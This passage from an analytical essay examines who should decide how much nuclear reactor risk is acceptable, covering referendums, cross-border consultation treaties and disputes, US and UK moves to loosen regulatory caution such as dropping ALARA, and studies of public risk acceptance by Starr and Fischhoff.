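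If fear after an accident produces a bad decision, voters need a way to revisit it. Switzerland handles this best. Parliament may change a law that voters approved, but opponents can force another vote by collecting 50,000 signatures within 100 days (Blackburn, 2026, *Switzerland heading towards referendum on construction of new nuclear plants*). Opponents of the 2026 law collected more than 131,000. They accuse parliament of ignoring the will of the people, but voters will make the final decision. Swedish voters did not get to do so when their parliament dropped the phase-out.

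### Distant majorities

A national vote gives someone who lives beside a plant no more say than someone at the other end of the country. Around 85 percent of voters in Vorarlberg, Austria's westernmost state, opposed the Zwentendorf plant, more than 400 kilometres away, and their votes were enough to tip the national result. Those voters rejected a risk that would have fallen mostly on people closer to the plant, but distant voters can just as easily impose one.

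The obvious remedy is a local veto, which protects the people at greatest individual risk. In February 1979 Swiss voters narrowly rejected an initiative that would have required the consent of the host municipality and its neighbours, and of every canton within 30 kilometres of a nuclear plant. But a local veto lets a few thousand people refuse a plant that supplies millions. Residents may also accept a plant for the jobs while people further away share the risk of fallout, which after Chernobyl contaminated land far beyond the local area.

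In the mid-1970s, about 20,000 people had also demonstrated in Vorarlberg against a plant that Switzerland planned to build a few kilometres from the Austrian town of Feldkirch. An Austrian vote could not have stopped the plant.

### Whether to have reactors and how safe to make them

Voters can eliminate the risk of a meltdown at a proposed plant by rejecting it, but approving the plant doesn't set a limit on the risk. Someone who votes yes might be accepting a core damage frequency of 1 in 10,000 a year or 1 in a million, because the ballot doesn't specify one. The regulator sets the limit afterwards, so even a large majority for nuclear power is poor evidence that the public accepts a particular limit.

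None of the votes in the table set a numerical limit on the risk of death or the frequency of accidents. Taiwan's 2025 question made the restart conditional on the regulator's approval and on confirmation that there were no safety concerns. A yes vote would therefore have left the regulator to decide what counted as a concern. Sweden's third option included stricter requirements but did not specify how strict they would be.

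A few ballots came closer to a choice about safety. The Swiss proposal of 2016 would have limited a reactor's age to 45 years, but age is only a crude guide to risk. In 1976 Californians rejected a proposition that would have restricted nuclear plants unless, among other conditions, two-thirds of the state legislature found their safety systems effective. Legislators would have made the judgement that regulators normally make, but the proposition did not specify what probability of failure they should accept.

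A government could ask voters to choose between a limit of 1 in 100,000 on the chance of a large radioactive release and a limit of 1 in a million with higher electricity bills. Critics would say that few people can picture the difference between such small chances, and researchers have run survey experiments to test how people understand them. Engineers would still have to calculate whether a plant met the limit, as they would if parliament had chosen it.

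## Giving neighbouring states a say

The Austrians who marched against the Swiss plant near Feldkirch had no vote in Switzerland, and no Swiss official was accountable to them. On one view, this makes a reactor licence less than fully legitimate. If people who live beside a plant should have some part in accepting its risk, it is hard to see why people a few kilometres away should be excluded because they live across a border.

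Another argument for giving neighbours a say is that a government may accept more risk from a reactor near its border than it would if it governed everyone exposed. Its country gets all the jobs and most of the electricity, but some of the harm from an accident would fall on people who can't vote the government out. Many European reactors are near borders, but this is weak evidence of such a bias, because borders often follow rivers and reactors need cooling water.

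### Fallout beyond the border

The Soviet Union did not immediately announce the Chernobyl accident. Two days later, radioactive particles on a worker's shoes set off an alarm at the Forsmark plant in Sweden, more than 1,000 kilometres away, and the Soviet government admitted the accident that evening. Rain brought the fallout down in patches across Europe. Britain restricted the sale of sheep from almost 10,000 farms and did not lift the last restrictions until 2012.

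The International Atomic Energy Agency has published figures for the land in each country where fallout left more than 37,000 becquerels of caesium-137 per square metre, a common threshold for calling land contaminated. (One becquerel is one radioactive decay a second.) Austria, which had refused to start its only reactor, had about 8,600 square kilometres of such land, a tenth of its territory. Belarus had about 46,500 and Ukraine, where the plant stands, about 42,000. Ukraine's share of the European total was therefore:

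42,000 ÷ 200,000 = 21 percent

Nearly four-fifths of the land contaminated by the Chernobyl accident lay outside what is now Ukraine, where the reactor stood. In 1986, however, Ukraine, Belarus and Russia were all part of the Soviet Union, which contained over 70 percent of the contaminated land. People can live safely on land just above the contamination threshold, so these areas are only a rough guide to who suffered most.

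The Fessenheim plant in France stood 1.5 kilometres from the German border and about 30 from Switzerland, according to ASNR, the French nuclear regulator. A German family across the Rhine could face the same individual risk as a French family at the same distance, but only the French government could close the plant. German politicians spent years calling for its closure before France shut both reactors in 2020.

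### Rights to know, to comment and to refuse

A right to be informed lets a neighbouring state prepare for an accident, and a right to comment lets it argue about a plant before the host country decides. None of the main treaties gives it a right to refuse, which it would need to stop the plant.

| | Who holds the right | Information | Comment | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convention on Nuclear Safety | Neighbouring governments | Yes, on request | Yes | No |
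| Espoo Convention | Neighbouring governments and their public | Yes | Yes | No |
| Aarhus Convention | Affected people, wherever they live | Yes | Yes | No |
| Euratom Treaty, Article 37 | European Commission | Yes | Yes | No |
| Liability treaties | People who suffer damage | No | No | No, only compensation |

The Convention on Nuclear Safety (1994) requires a country planning a new plant to consult neighbours the plant is likely to affect. If they ask, the country must also give them enough information to assess the danger themselves. The treaty relies on countries reviewing one another's reports, and it sets no limit on how likely an accident may be.

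The Espoo Convention, in force since 1997, is more demanding. The host country must notify any country likely to suffer significant harm from a project, send it an environmental assessment that covers reasonable alternatives, and take "due account" of what its government and public say. A committee examines complaints, and the member countries decide whether to endorse its findings. The Aarhus Convention of 1998 gives rights to people rather than governments and forbids discrimination by nationality or place of residence, so a German can demand a hearing on a British plant.

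Within the European Union, the Euratom Treaty requires a government to send the Commission its plans for radioactive discharges, and the Commission gives an opinion on whether they could contaminate another member state. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 1988 that the government must send the data before it authorises the discharges, so that the opinion can still influence the decision. The case arose from German local authorities' challenge to the Cattenom plant in France, near the borders with Luxembourg and Germany. The opinion does not bind the government. The treaty comes closest to a veto in Article 34, which requires the Commission's consent for "particularly dangerous experiments" that could affect another member state. That article does not cover ordinary power stations, and it does not let the neighbouring state itself give or refuse consent.

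### Hinkley Point C and the word "likely"

In March 2013 the British government approved Hinkley Point C without consulting other countries. An Taisce, Ireland's National Trust, challenged the approval in court. The energy secretary argued that the plant was not likely to have significant effects on another state's environment. Burges Salmon's *Nuclear Law Summer 2014* (2014) reports that the Court of Appeal dismissed the claim in August 2014.

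The dispute was about whether a very improbable disaster counts as a "likely" effect. The British government thought it did not. The Espoo committee found that Britain had not met its obligations, and the Aarhus committee found that Britain had not properly informed the German public. The Consultation Institute's *UK censured for failing to abide by Aarhus Convention* quotes a finding that authorities must consider how bad an accident would be "even if the risk of an accident is very small".

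The committees had the better argument, because if a low accident frequency is enough to excuse a government from consulting its neighbours, those neighbours never get to question the calculation behind it. But under the committees' approach, almost any large reactor in Europe could require consultation with much of the continent, because nobody can rule out a severe accident in which wind carries radioactive material across borders.

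In 2017 the Espoo committee asked Britain to suspend work on the Hinkley plant, according to The Energy Mix, a Canadian news site. EUobserver's *Nuclear accountability curbed by EU politics and industry interests* (2017) describes how the member countries met in Minsk that June but endorsed no decision. The following month the UK government (2017) wrote to Germany, still denying any breach but inviting comments. In February 2019 the member countries adopted a decision on Hinkley by a three-quarters majority and restated that their decisions were binding, according to the Council of the European Union's *Espoo Convention* (2019). The developer, which had already been building for years, continued construction.

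### Astravets and Temelín

Lithuania had more to fear from a plant that Belarus was building at Astravets (also spelled Ostrovets), 40 kilometres from Vilnius. The Lithuanian government told other EU members in a note that a severe accident would affect up to a third of Lithuania's population (Council of the European Union, *Intermediary Sessions of the Meetings of the Parties to the Convention*, 2018). Lithuania did not oppose nuclear power as such, and had run its own Chernobyl-type reactors at Ignalina, close to the Belarusian border, until the end of 2009.

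Lithuania complained mainly about the site, which it said Belarus had chosen before finishing the cross-border assessment. The Espoo committee found that Belarus had not given enough information to justify the choice. Belarus invited an International Atomic Energy Agency mission in 2017, but Lithuania said Belarus had excluded population density, earthquakes and geology from the review. The parties to the Espoo Convention adopted decisions against Belarus in 2014 and 2019, and the parties to the Aarhus Convention had adopted three by 2017.

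The Belarusian Foreign Ministry (2019) replied that the Espoo Convention contains no test of "sufficient" information and that the committee had not explained what was missing. This was a fair complaint if true, since a government can't supply missing information that nobody has identified. But it does not answer the charge that Belarus chose the site too early.

Belarus started the first reactor in November 2020. Two years later it left the Aarhus Convention, whose members had suspended its privileges because it had shut down an environmental group. Lithuania turned to economic pressure. Its government treated the 2019 decision as grounds for refusing the plant's electricity, according to The Lithuania Tribune's *Lithuania now has substantial legal arguments to deny access for electricity*. A boycott can reduce the plant's income, but it doesn't by itself remove the risk to Vilnius, 40 kilometres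 away.

Austria had more leverage over Temelín, a Czech plant about 60 kilometres from its border, because it could veto the Czech Republic's entry to the European Union. As the plant prepared to start in 2000, Austrian protesters blocked border crossings and some politicians wanted to keep the Czech Republic out of the EU. In agreements over the next year, the Czech government accepted a wider safety review, further improvements and a hotline between the two countries. Austria had no veto over the plant itself, and the Czech government still started the reactors. The country joined the EU in 2004.

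The province of Upper Austria also tried to use property law, asking an Austrian court to stop radiation from Temelín reaching farmland the province owned near the border. In 2009 the Court of Justice ruled that Austrian courts could not disregard the plant's Czech permits while giving legal weight to Austrian ones. Otherwise a judge in one country could have closed a plant that another country had licensed.

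When the Czech Republic planned more reactors at Temelín, it began the environmental assessment before choosing a design. The Aarhus committee accepted this but said the public must also be able to participate effectively in the later permitting stage, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Law Case Chart* (2024). Without knowing the design, people can comment usefully on the site but can't check the reactors' safety systems.

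### Extending the life of old reactors

Many of Europe's reactors are now reaching the end of their 40-year design life. In 2015 Belgium allowed two reactors at Doel, near the Dutch border, to run for ten more years without an environmental assessment. The Court of Justice ruled in 2019 that the extension and related major works had needed an assessment first, including of effects across the border. But it allowed Belgian judges to keep the extension in force temporarily if closure would seriously threaten the electricity supply. Belgium later carried out the assessment, and both reactors ran until 2025, as planned.

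French operating licences have no end date, but the regulator reviews each reactor every ten years. Italy asked to be consulted about extending the reactors' lifetimes, and *The lifetime extension of French nuclear power plants* (Italy's Practice, 2022) found no French reply. In June 2023, without a cross-border assessment, the regulator cleared Tricastin 1, in the Rhône valley, to keep operating. The Espoo committee found France in breach in November 2025, according to *Lifetime extension of Tricastin-1 was found to be in non-compliance* (Joint Project, 2025).

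The finding was due to go to the member countries in Geneva in the first week of December 2026. Anti-nuclear groups issued a statement accusing France of planning to block it (nuclear-news, *Espoo Convention under pressure*, 2026). One country's objection would not necessarily do so, since the 2019 decisions on Belarus and Britain passed by a vote. In June the EU, speaking for all its member states, including France, had stressed "the enduring importance of meaningful transboundary consultation" for nuclear plants (Council of the European Union, *Convention on Environmental Impact Assessment in a Transboundary Context*, 2026).

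### Challenging the subsidies

Austria has also tried to stop new plants by challenging their public funding. In 2020 the Court of Justice upheld the Commission's approval of British aid for Hinkley Point C. The court held that EU law leaves each member state free to choose nuclear power, but that the Commission may not approve aid for a project that breaks EU environmental law.

Austria won its case over Paks II, a Hungarian nuclear plant. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-59/23 P* (2025) announced that the judges had annulled the European Commission's approval of Hungary's aid because the Commission had not checked whether Hungary could lawfully give the building contract directly to a Russian company. The ruling did not concern the risk of an accident, and eleven months later Makuch (2026), in *‘Deliberate negligence’*, described the Russian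 state company Rosatom as still building the plant. Subsidy cases can make a reactor harder to finance, but they are a poor way to examine whether it is safe.

### Compensation after an accident

Neighbours who can't refuse a risk might still expect compensation if an accident happens. The Soviet Union belonged to no nuclear liability treaty in 1986 and paid foreign victims of Chernobyl nothing. Most of western Europe now belongs to the Paris Convention and much of eastern Europe to the Vienna Convention. Both make the plant's operator liable without proof of fault, but let governments cap the amount it owes. Claims usually go through the courts of the country where the accident happened.

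Under rules in force since 2022, countries in the Paris system must make the operator liable for at least €700 million. Those that have also joined a supplementary treaty add public money to bring the total to €1.5 billion. If an accident did €50 billion of damage, that would cover:

1.5 ÷ 50 = 3 percent

Victims at home and abroad would have to share the capped compensation. Germany and Switzerland put no cap on an operator's liability, but a bankrupt company can't pay unlimited damages. The UK government's *Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage* (2025) reproduces another treaty, which sets up an international fund to increase the money available and reserves half of that fund for damage outside the host country. Even so, low caps strengthen the argument about incentives, since neither the operator nor its government has to pay for most of the harm a large accident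 would do abroad.

### The case against a foreign veto

Host governments reply that their own people bear most of the risk. This is usually true of individual risk, though less so at Fessenheim. But an accident can also contaminate large areas of other countries, as Chernobyl did.

Their stronger argument is that an Austrian veto over Czech and Hungarian reactors would let Austrian voters choose the energy policy of countries where they pay no taxes and would not suffer the power cuts. A country with several neighbours would need all of them to agree. A veto can also harm other countries, because the coal or gas plant built instead would send smoke and carbon dioxide abroad.

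A common safety limit would be less intrusive than a veto. Neighbours would help decide how much risk any reactor may impose, but each country could still decide whether to have reactors. The EU moved towards such a limit in 2014, when it made avoiding early and large radioactive releases an objective for new plants. It did not say how unlikely such a release must be, so national regulators still decide that.

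### What consultation has changed

Britain now consults much more widely. The Planning Inspectorate, which examines applications for major projects in England, has sent notices to other countries on the basis that a significant cross-border effect is likely. It notified Ireland about Sizewell C in July 2020, and Ireland held a nationwide consultation, according to Wicklow County Council's *Decision on the Development Consent Application for the Sizewell C*. Two years later the Inspectorate told the Irish government that Britain had approved the station.

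Some neighbours also hold regular talks. A joint French and Luxembourg commission on nuclear safety held its 24th meeting in June 2026 (Chronicle.lu, *Franco-Luxembourg Joint Commission Praises Cooperation on Nuclear Safety*, 2026). Such meetings give a small country access to the people who run a plant like Cattenom, and probably help its emergency planning more than a lawsuit would.

France has put six old reactors through environmental assessment, including Tricastin 3 and 4. Austria is taking part in the review of those two, and its environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt, says it wants to recommend ways to reduce or eliminate possible harm to Austria. But Joint Project's *France conducts EIA for lifetime extension of 900 MW reactor fleet* (2026) objects that France assessed no alternatives and gave no long-term forecast of its energy needs. If so, Austrians can suggest how to make the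 reactors safer, but they have little information with which to argue that France could do without them.

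## Letting elected governments reset the regulator's caution

Some elected governments now complain that nuclear regulators accept too little risk, while neighbouring states and local objectors mostly complain that they accept too much. These governments see how much risk a country tolerates as a political choice, so they think ministers or a president should be able to tell a regulator that it has become too cautious.

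The regulators' narrow role gives some support to letting elected governments set the level of caution. If a regulator can't consider what a country loses when a plant is delayed or never built, somebody else has to, and voters can at least remove a government whose judgement they dislike. Anyone who thinks a government may demand more caution after an accident also needs a reason why it may never demand less.

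### Deaths from the alternatives

The main argument for less caution is that people die from whatever replaces a reactor. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha tested this for Germany in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (2022). They used hourly records from power plants to predict how each plant would have run if Germany had not closed reactors after Fukushima, and compared the prediction with what happened. Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity. In a 2019 version of the study, they estimated that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. At that rate, deaths from the closures would pass the common estimate of 4,000 for Chernobyl in less than four years, though that estimate covers only the most exposed groups.

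However, the Bundestag, not a regulator, closed those reactors. The study is good evidence that too much caution can kill people, but it also suggests that elected politicians can be too cautious.

Severnini (2017) studied a case where a regulator played a larger part. In 1985 the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal utility, shut two large nuclear plants after the NRC stepped up its inspections. Coal plants replaced most of the electricity, and babies born where pollution rose most had lower birth weights. But the nuclear plants had serious safety problems, and we can't tell from the study how likely an accident would have been if they had kept running.

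The argument is weaker for reactors that nobody has built yet. A new reactor probably saves many lives if it replaces a coal plant but few if it replaces a wind farm. Looser rules also save lives only if they get more reactors built, and high costs and weak demand may have held back American orders as much as regulation did.

### What Congress and the president ordered

Congress acted first, with the ADVANCE Act of July 2024, which passed the House by 393 votes to 13 and the Senate by 88 to 2. The act required the NRC to regulate efficiently and in a way that "does not unnecessarily limit" nuclear energy or its benefits to society, but it did not specify how much extra risk, if any, the NRC should accept in return.

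President Trump went much further in Executive Order 14300 of May 23, 2025, which appears in the Federal Register as *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025). Trump accused the NRC of trying to protect Americans from "the most remote risks" without proper regard for the cost, and pointed out that other forms of energy carry risks too. The order set a goal of 400 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2050, up from about 100 in 2024. It told the NRC to:

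- decide within 18 months whether a company may build and run a new reactor, and within a year whether an existing one may keep running;
- reconsider the assumption that harm is proportional to dose even at the lowest doses, and the rule that doses be "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA);
- limit its review of designs that the Defense or Energy Department has tested to risks that those departments have not already addressed;
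- cut its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to the legal minimum;
- finish rewriting its regulations within 18 months, working with the White House budget office and the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting team.

One of Trump's complaints was that the NRC makes plants guard against radiation "below naturally occurring levels". But people receive a plant's radiation on top of the natural dose. If harm is proportional to dose, an extra 0.1 mSv does the same harm whatever the natural level is.

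The order, like the Act, contains no figure for acceptable risk. It also applies only as far as existing law allows, so the NRC must still require adequate protection. Under the 1987 court ruling, the NRC still can't consider cost when deciding what protection is adequate.

The NRC has softened some of the instructions. Under a rule it finished in October 2026, applicants may use test data from the Energy and Defense Departments. They must still meet the NRC's requirements and identify any differences between the test reactor and the commercial one, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026).

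The NRC followed the instruction on its advisory committee more closely. In November 2026 it announced that the committee would concentrate on new designs and other issues important to safety (Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026)). The committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, supported the change. The change may well save effort on routine cases, but somebody has to decide which cases are routine before the independent experts look at them.

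### Dismissing commissioners

In June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner and former NRC chairman. The law required a specific cause for dismissal, but Hanson said Trump had given none. A White House spokeswoman said organisations work better when their leaders are rowing in the same direction.

A year later the Supreme Court largely settled that a president may do this. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, the justices ruled six to three that Congress could not protect members of the Federal Trade Commission from dismissal. They reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to remove anyone who uses it. On the same day, they upheld similar protections for governors of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, because of its distinct history.

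The ruling did not mention the NRC, but the NRC also issues binding rules and decides cases, and the law protected its commissioners from removal in almost the same words. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can probably now remove members of dozens of such agencies without cause. It suggests that Congress could respond by requiring more than a simple majority for an agency's decisions. At the NRC, where no party may hold more than three of the five seats, a four-vote requirement would mean that a party with three seats needed at least one other member's vote.

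A regulator whose head the president can dismiss can still be a good one. The Environmental Protection Agency has always worked this way, and the Kemeny commission recommended something similar for nuclear power after Three Mile Island. But Congress gave the NRC its powers in 1974 on the understanding that its commissioners would be harder to dismiss. The dissenting justices and Justice Gorsuch, who agreed with the majority, suggested that Congress might never have given such agencies so much power without that protection.

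### Replacing ALARA with thresholds

American rules limit the radiation dose a worker or a member of the public may receive in a year. ALARA also requires companies to reduce doses below those limits where they reasonably can, much as ALARP does for risk in Britain. In July 2026 the NRC proposed to drop the ALARA requirement.

The NRC made its case in *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC’s Radiation Protection Framework*. It argued that companies had come to treat every available dose reduction as compulsory, partly because they feared enforcement. Suppose a plant could spend $400,000 on shielding that would spare 20 workers 1 mSv each. On HSE's estimate of cancer risk, the number of deaths prevented would be:

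20 × 5/100,000 = 0.001

That comes to $400 million per death prevented. A manager who took "reasonably" seriously would refuse to buy the shielding, but the NRC thinks many managers would buy it.

In place of ALARA, companies would have to take set precautions as doses pass certain thresholds. The NRC's examples include training at 1 mSv a year and individual monitoring at 5 mSv. Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC’s proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026), from the American Nuclear Society's magazine, describes the main changes:

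| | Now | Proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly limit for workers | 50 mSv | 50 mSv, or up to 100 mSv in one year if the five-year average stays below 50 |
| Yearly limit for the public | 1 mSv | 1 mSv |
| Duty below those limits | ALARA | Set precautions at dose thresholds |
| Yearly limit on the dose from a plant's releases | 0.1 mSv | 0.25 mSv, or more if the company can justify it on cost |

The new allowance for workers looks alarming but would not increase the largest dose they could receive over five years, which is already 250 mSv. The change to releases matters more for people nearby. On HSE's estimate, someone who received 0.25 mSv a year would have a yearly risk of:

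0.25 × 5/100,000 = about 1 in 80,000

That is slightly above the British benchmark of 1 in 100,000 for new stations, although plants normally release much less than the rules allow.

The NRC called the linear model of radiation harm the most appropriate one available, despite Trump's claim that it lacks a sound scientific basis. It found no scientific consensus on a dose below which radiation causes no cancer, so it also rejected a system based only on fixed limits. It argued for dropping ALARA because the rule had been badly applied, without claiming that low doses are harmless. Even the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Will Politics Put More People’s Health at Risk from Radiation Exposure?*, which defends ALARA, concedes that the law never defined "reasonably achievable" and that companies often interpret it for themselves.

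The NRC's estimate of the savings is surprisingly small for a rule that it blames for great economic costs. It expects the industry to save $9.53 million a year, or about $100,000 per power reactor even if every dollar went to reactors. If preventing a death is worth $10 million, close to the figures American agencies use, the saving is worth about one life a year. On HSE's estimate, one death corresponds to 20,000 mSv spread over any number of people:

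100,000 workers × 0.2 mSv = 20,000 mSv

So if 100,000 workers each received an extra 0.2 mSv a year, the harm would roughly cancel the industry's savings. Doses may not rise that much, since companies may keep their present programmes and some of the savings would come from less reporting. The NRC also expects benefits it could not quantify. But an agency that wants to accept slightly more risk for a lower cost could publish a calculation like this and let people challenge it.

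The proposal is not yet final. The public comment period closed on August 31, and the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) gives February 17, 2027 as the expected date for the final rule, almost three months after the deadline in Trump's order. The Energy Department has already stopped using ALARA, according to McDermott's *As Trump boosts nuclear power* (2026).

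### The British taskforce

The British government also decided that its regulators were too cautious, but it started with a review. In 2025 it set up the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce under John Fingleton, a former head of the competition regulator. The taskforce published its report in November, with 47 recommendations. It argued that regulators and companies had become too risk-averse, and that ALARP in practice encouraged heavy spending on risks that were already very small. It called for a review of what level of risk is tolerable and clearer guidance on when a company has done enough.

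The government accepted the recommendations in principle within days and promised to carry them out within two years. It has since asked its expert panel to advise on tolerability. ONR's proposed Regulatory Focus Levels would move in the direction the taskforce wanted.

British ministers can give ONR general directions, but they normally can't tell it how to decide a particular case. This limit is sensible because ministers who change the standard for every plant have to defend the change in general terms, but they could intervene for a single plant simply to help a favoured company.

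### The case against political direction

Critics think the American changes undo the 1974 separation of nuclear regulation from promotion. Trump's order makes "facilitating nuclear power" part of the NRC's mission, as it once was part of the AEC's. The NRC cited an energy emergency and global competition in artificial intelligence when it defended the ALARA proposal. Allison Macfarlane, who chaired the NRC under President Obama, warned that a regulator without independence from politics and industry risks an accident. Gregory Jaczko, another former chairman, condemned the order as a threat to safety.

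The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a think tank, made a similar charge in September 2026, objecting especially that the NRC must now submit its rules to the White House for approval. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, rejected the charge in an interview reported by Murphy (2026) in *US nuclear regulator’s overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*. He said that the NRC follows the administration's general policies, as other executive agencies do, but that "we make and we own our regulatory decisions". He added that the NRC would miss its 18-month target if a review needed more time. *‘Independence does not mean isolation’* (Acharya, 2026) takes its title from a shorter statement of his position in June.

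The NRC's decision to keep the linear model supports Nieh's position, since it contradicted the president on a point of science. Nieh's assurances are weaker evidence, because a chairman the president can dismiss has reason to give them whether or not they are true.

Three days after that interview, Senator Patty Murray and Representative Marcy Kaptur, both senior Democrats, sent Nieh a letter, published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026). They supported efficient regulation but doubted that the NRC had studied the combined effect of 27 rulemakings. They asked for the scientific basis for replacing ALARA, an assessment of the total dose to workers, and any formal objections from the NRC's staff. These requests are reasonable, particularly the last, because the staff may have noticed problems that don't appear in the published proposal.

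Radiation scientists have given the proposal a mixed reception. Amir Bahadori of Kansas State University told Nuclear News that it was broadly consistent with current knowledge but left out important studies supporting the linear model. Two large studies of radiation workers have so far linked some cancers to radiation dose, even at low levels. Bahadori also thought that today's very low limits on releases make it easy to rebut claims that plants harm people living nearby, so the industry could lose some trust if the limits were raised.

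Nicole Martinez of Clemson University favoured the move to thresholds but wanted individual monitoring to start at 1 mSv a year, not 5. She didn't see how the NRC could relax the annual limit for workers without considering their lifetime dose, and suspected that parts of the proposal replaced one kind of subjectivity with another.

### Who may change the tolerance, and by what procedure

Much of this dispute confuses the question of who has the authority to accept more risk with the question of how they should do it. Congress has the best claim to the authority, because it wrote the adequate protection standard and can amend it. A president also has an electoral mandate, but can't repeal a statute. The president's wishes can legitimately count in decisions about ALARA. The NRC considers the dose limits sufficient for adequate protection, so in its view ALARA goes beyond what adequate protection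 requires, and the law allows the NRC to weigh the cost of such additional measures.

A government with the authority to accept more risk can still do it badly if it mixes questions of fact with value judgements. A new government may reasonably disagree with the last one about whether preventing a cancer is worth $400 million, but an election doesn't change whether a small dose of radiation causes that cancer. Trump's order mixed the two by calling the linear model flawed before the NRC had reconsidered it. The NRC's proposal separates them better, but it presents the change mostly as a matter of clarity and hardly discusses how much extra risk people should accept.

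American courts make a similar distinction. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009), the Supreme Court held that an agency may change its policy without proving the new one better, but must give a fuller explanation if it contradicts its earlier findings of fact. In 2021 the NRC refused petitions to drop ALARA, explaining that the rule required only reasonable measures, not the lowest possible dose. It now says this description is still correct, but companies and inspectors have not applied the rule that way. A court would probably want evidence that they have not.

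Greenwald (2026), writing for the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which supports advanced reactors, argued that any change to radiation rules should rest on the best available science and a process that keeps the public's trust. The industry has a reason to want this too, since a reactor may run for 60 years or more and a later government could reverse a change that people saw as a political favour. Murray and Kaptur asked Nieh what results would lead the NRC to restore a requirement it had dropped. If the NRC named in advance results such as a certain rise in workers' average dose, people could check whether dropping the requirement had worked without trusting the government that ordered it.

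## Whether the risks people already bear show what they accept

Anyone who sets a limit on reactor risk needs some idea of how much risk people will accept. Regulators in the United States and Britain looked to the risks people already bear. The NRC set its health objectives at 0.1 percent of the accident and cancer risks Americans already face, and HSE compared its limits with the risks of dangerous jobs, road traffic and household electricity. A regulator can claim that limits based on these risks apply the public's own standard only if people have accepted the risks. Otherwise, the limits are the regulator's own choice, and it needs some other authority for them.

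### Starr's curves

Chauncey Starr, an engineer who later contributed to the debate on the NRC's safety goals, made the best-known attempt to use statistics to find the public's standard. In 1969 he argued that society had reached a rough balance between risk and benefit by trial and error, so accident records should show where that balance lay. Economists call this method revealed preference because it infers what people want from what they do. Otway and Cohen (1975) point out in *Revealed Preferences* that Starr had to assume that national accident records show consistent patterns and that past preferences last long enough to predict future ones.

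Starr plotted the risk of death from various activities against their benefit in dollars per person. He separated voluntary activities, such as hunting and skiing, from involuntary ones, and concluded that the public would accept voluntary risks "roughly 1000 times greater" than involuntary ones. He also found that the accepted risk rose with about the cube of the benefit, so people would take about eight times the risk for twice the benefit. People seemed to judge other risks by comparing them with the chance of dying from disease.

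Otway and Cohen fitted new lines to Starr's data and got quite different results from his. For voluntary activities, risk rose with the 1.8th power of benefit, so doubling the benefit multiplied the accepted risk by about 3.5. For involuntary activities, it rose with roughly the sixth power, so doubling the benefit multiplied the risk by about 64. The two lines crossed, so no single ratio between voluntary and involuntary risks could hold at every level of benefit.

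The involuntary line rested on only four points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. Starr had given natural hazards no benefit, so their position along the benefit axis was arbitrary. He valued electricity at about $1,000 per person a year by estimating how much national income would fall without it. Otway and Cohen showed that another reasonable method, based on the industry's output, gave about $100. Under Starr's third-power rule, that choice alone would change the acceptable risk by a factor of:

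10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000

This is as large as the whole gap he had found between voluntary and involuntary risks. Starr carefully qualified his results, but Otway and Cohen complained that others cited them almost as laws of behaviour. It is still plausible that people object more to a risk somebody imposes on them, but a regulator can't use Starr's data to work out how much more.

### Asking people directly

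In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked people directly what risks they would accept. They recruited 76 people in Oregon through the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, and gave them a list of 30 activities and technologies, including swimming, vaccinations, handguns and nuclear power. Some participants rated each item's benefit to society, and others rated its risk of death. Everyone then judged whether each item's present risk was too high, acceptable or lower than it needed to be, and by what factor it should change. They also rated each risk on nine characteristics, such as whether people take it voluntarily, how well science understands it and whether it kills many people at once.

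Participants judged the existing risk "acceptable" in only 40 percent of their answers. In half they wanted the activity to be safer, and in 10 percent they thought it could be riskier. If existing risks showed what people accept, most of the answers should have been "acceptable". Participants allowed somewhat more risk from activities they considered more beneficial, but benefit explained less than a fifth of the variation.

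Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the study with 75 Americans whom they had recruited online in 2013. This time participants called the present risk acceptable in 66 percent of judgements and wanted more safety in 26 percent. The link between benefit and acceptable risk disappeared. Some of their average ratings show how little the answers follow a simple rule:

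| | Perceived risk | Times safer it should be | Dread (1 to 7) | Kills many at once (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handguns | 77 | 1.0–1.1 | 4.4 | 4.0 |
| Nuclear power | 64 | 2.5–2.7 | 5.3 | 6.0 |
| Motor vehicles | 50 | 4.7–7.9 | 2.6 | 4.1 |
| Commercial aviation | 34 | 0.7–0.8 | 4.5 | 6.0 |
| X-rays | 20 | 0.8–1.1 | 2.5 | 2.0 |

(The ranges cover participants who had first rated risks and those who had first rated benefits. A factor below 1 means the activity could be riskier.)

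Participants thought handguns were the most dangerous item on the list but wanted little change in their risk. They considered nuclear power riskier than cars but wanted a larger improvement in cars. The samples were small, and the 2013 group leaned towards the Democrats, so the individual figures are rough. Participants also rated motor vehicles and commercial aviation as more voluntary than involuntary, although Starr had counted both as involuntary.

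The factor of 2.5 applies to the risk people imagined, which may be far from the risk a plant imposes, so it would be a mistake to turn the factor into a safety limit. Someone who believes that reactors kill thousands of people a year and wants them 2.5 times safer might be content with existing plants after seeing the evidence.

### Why reactors seem different

In the 1978 study, the nine characteristics largely reduced to two dimensions. The first, usually called dread, covered whether an accident would be catastrophic and fatal and whether people felt a gut-level fear of it. The second covered how new and poorly understood the risk was. Nuclear power stood out on both. By 2013 it ranked only tenth of the 30 items for unfamiliarity, but participants still rated it the most dreaded, the least voluntary and the least controllable.

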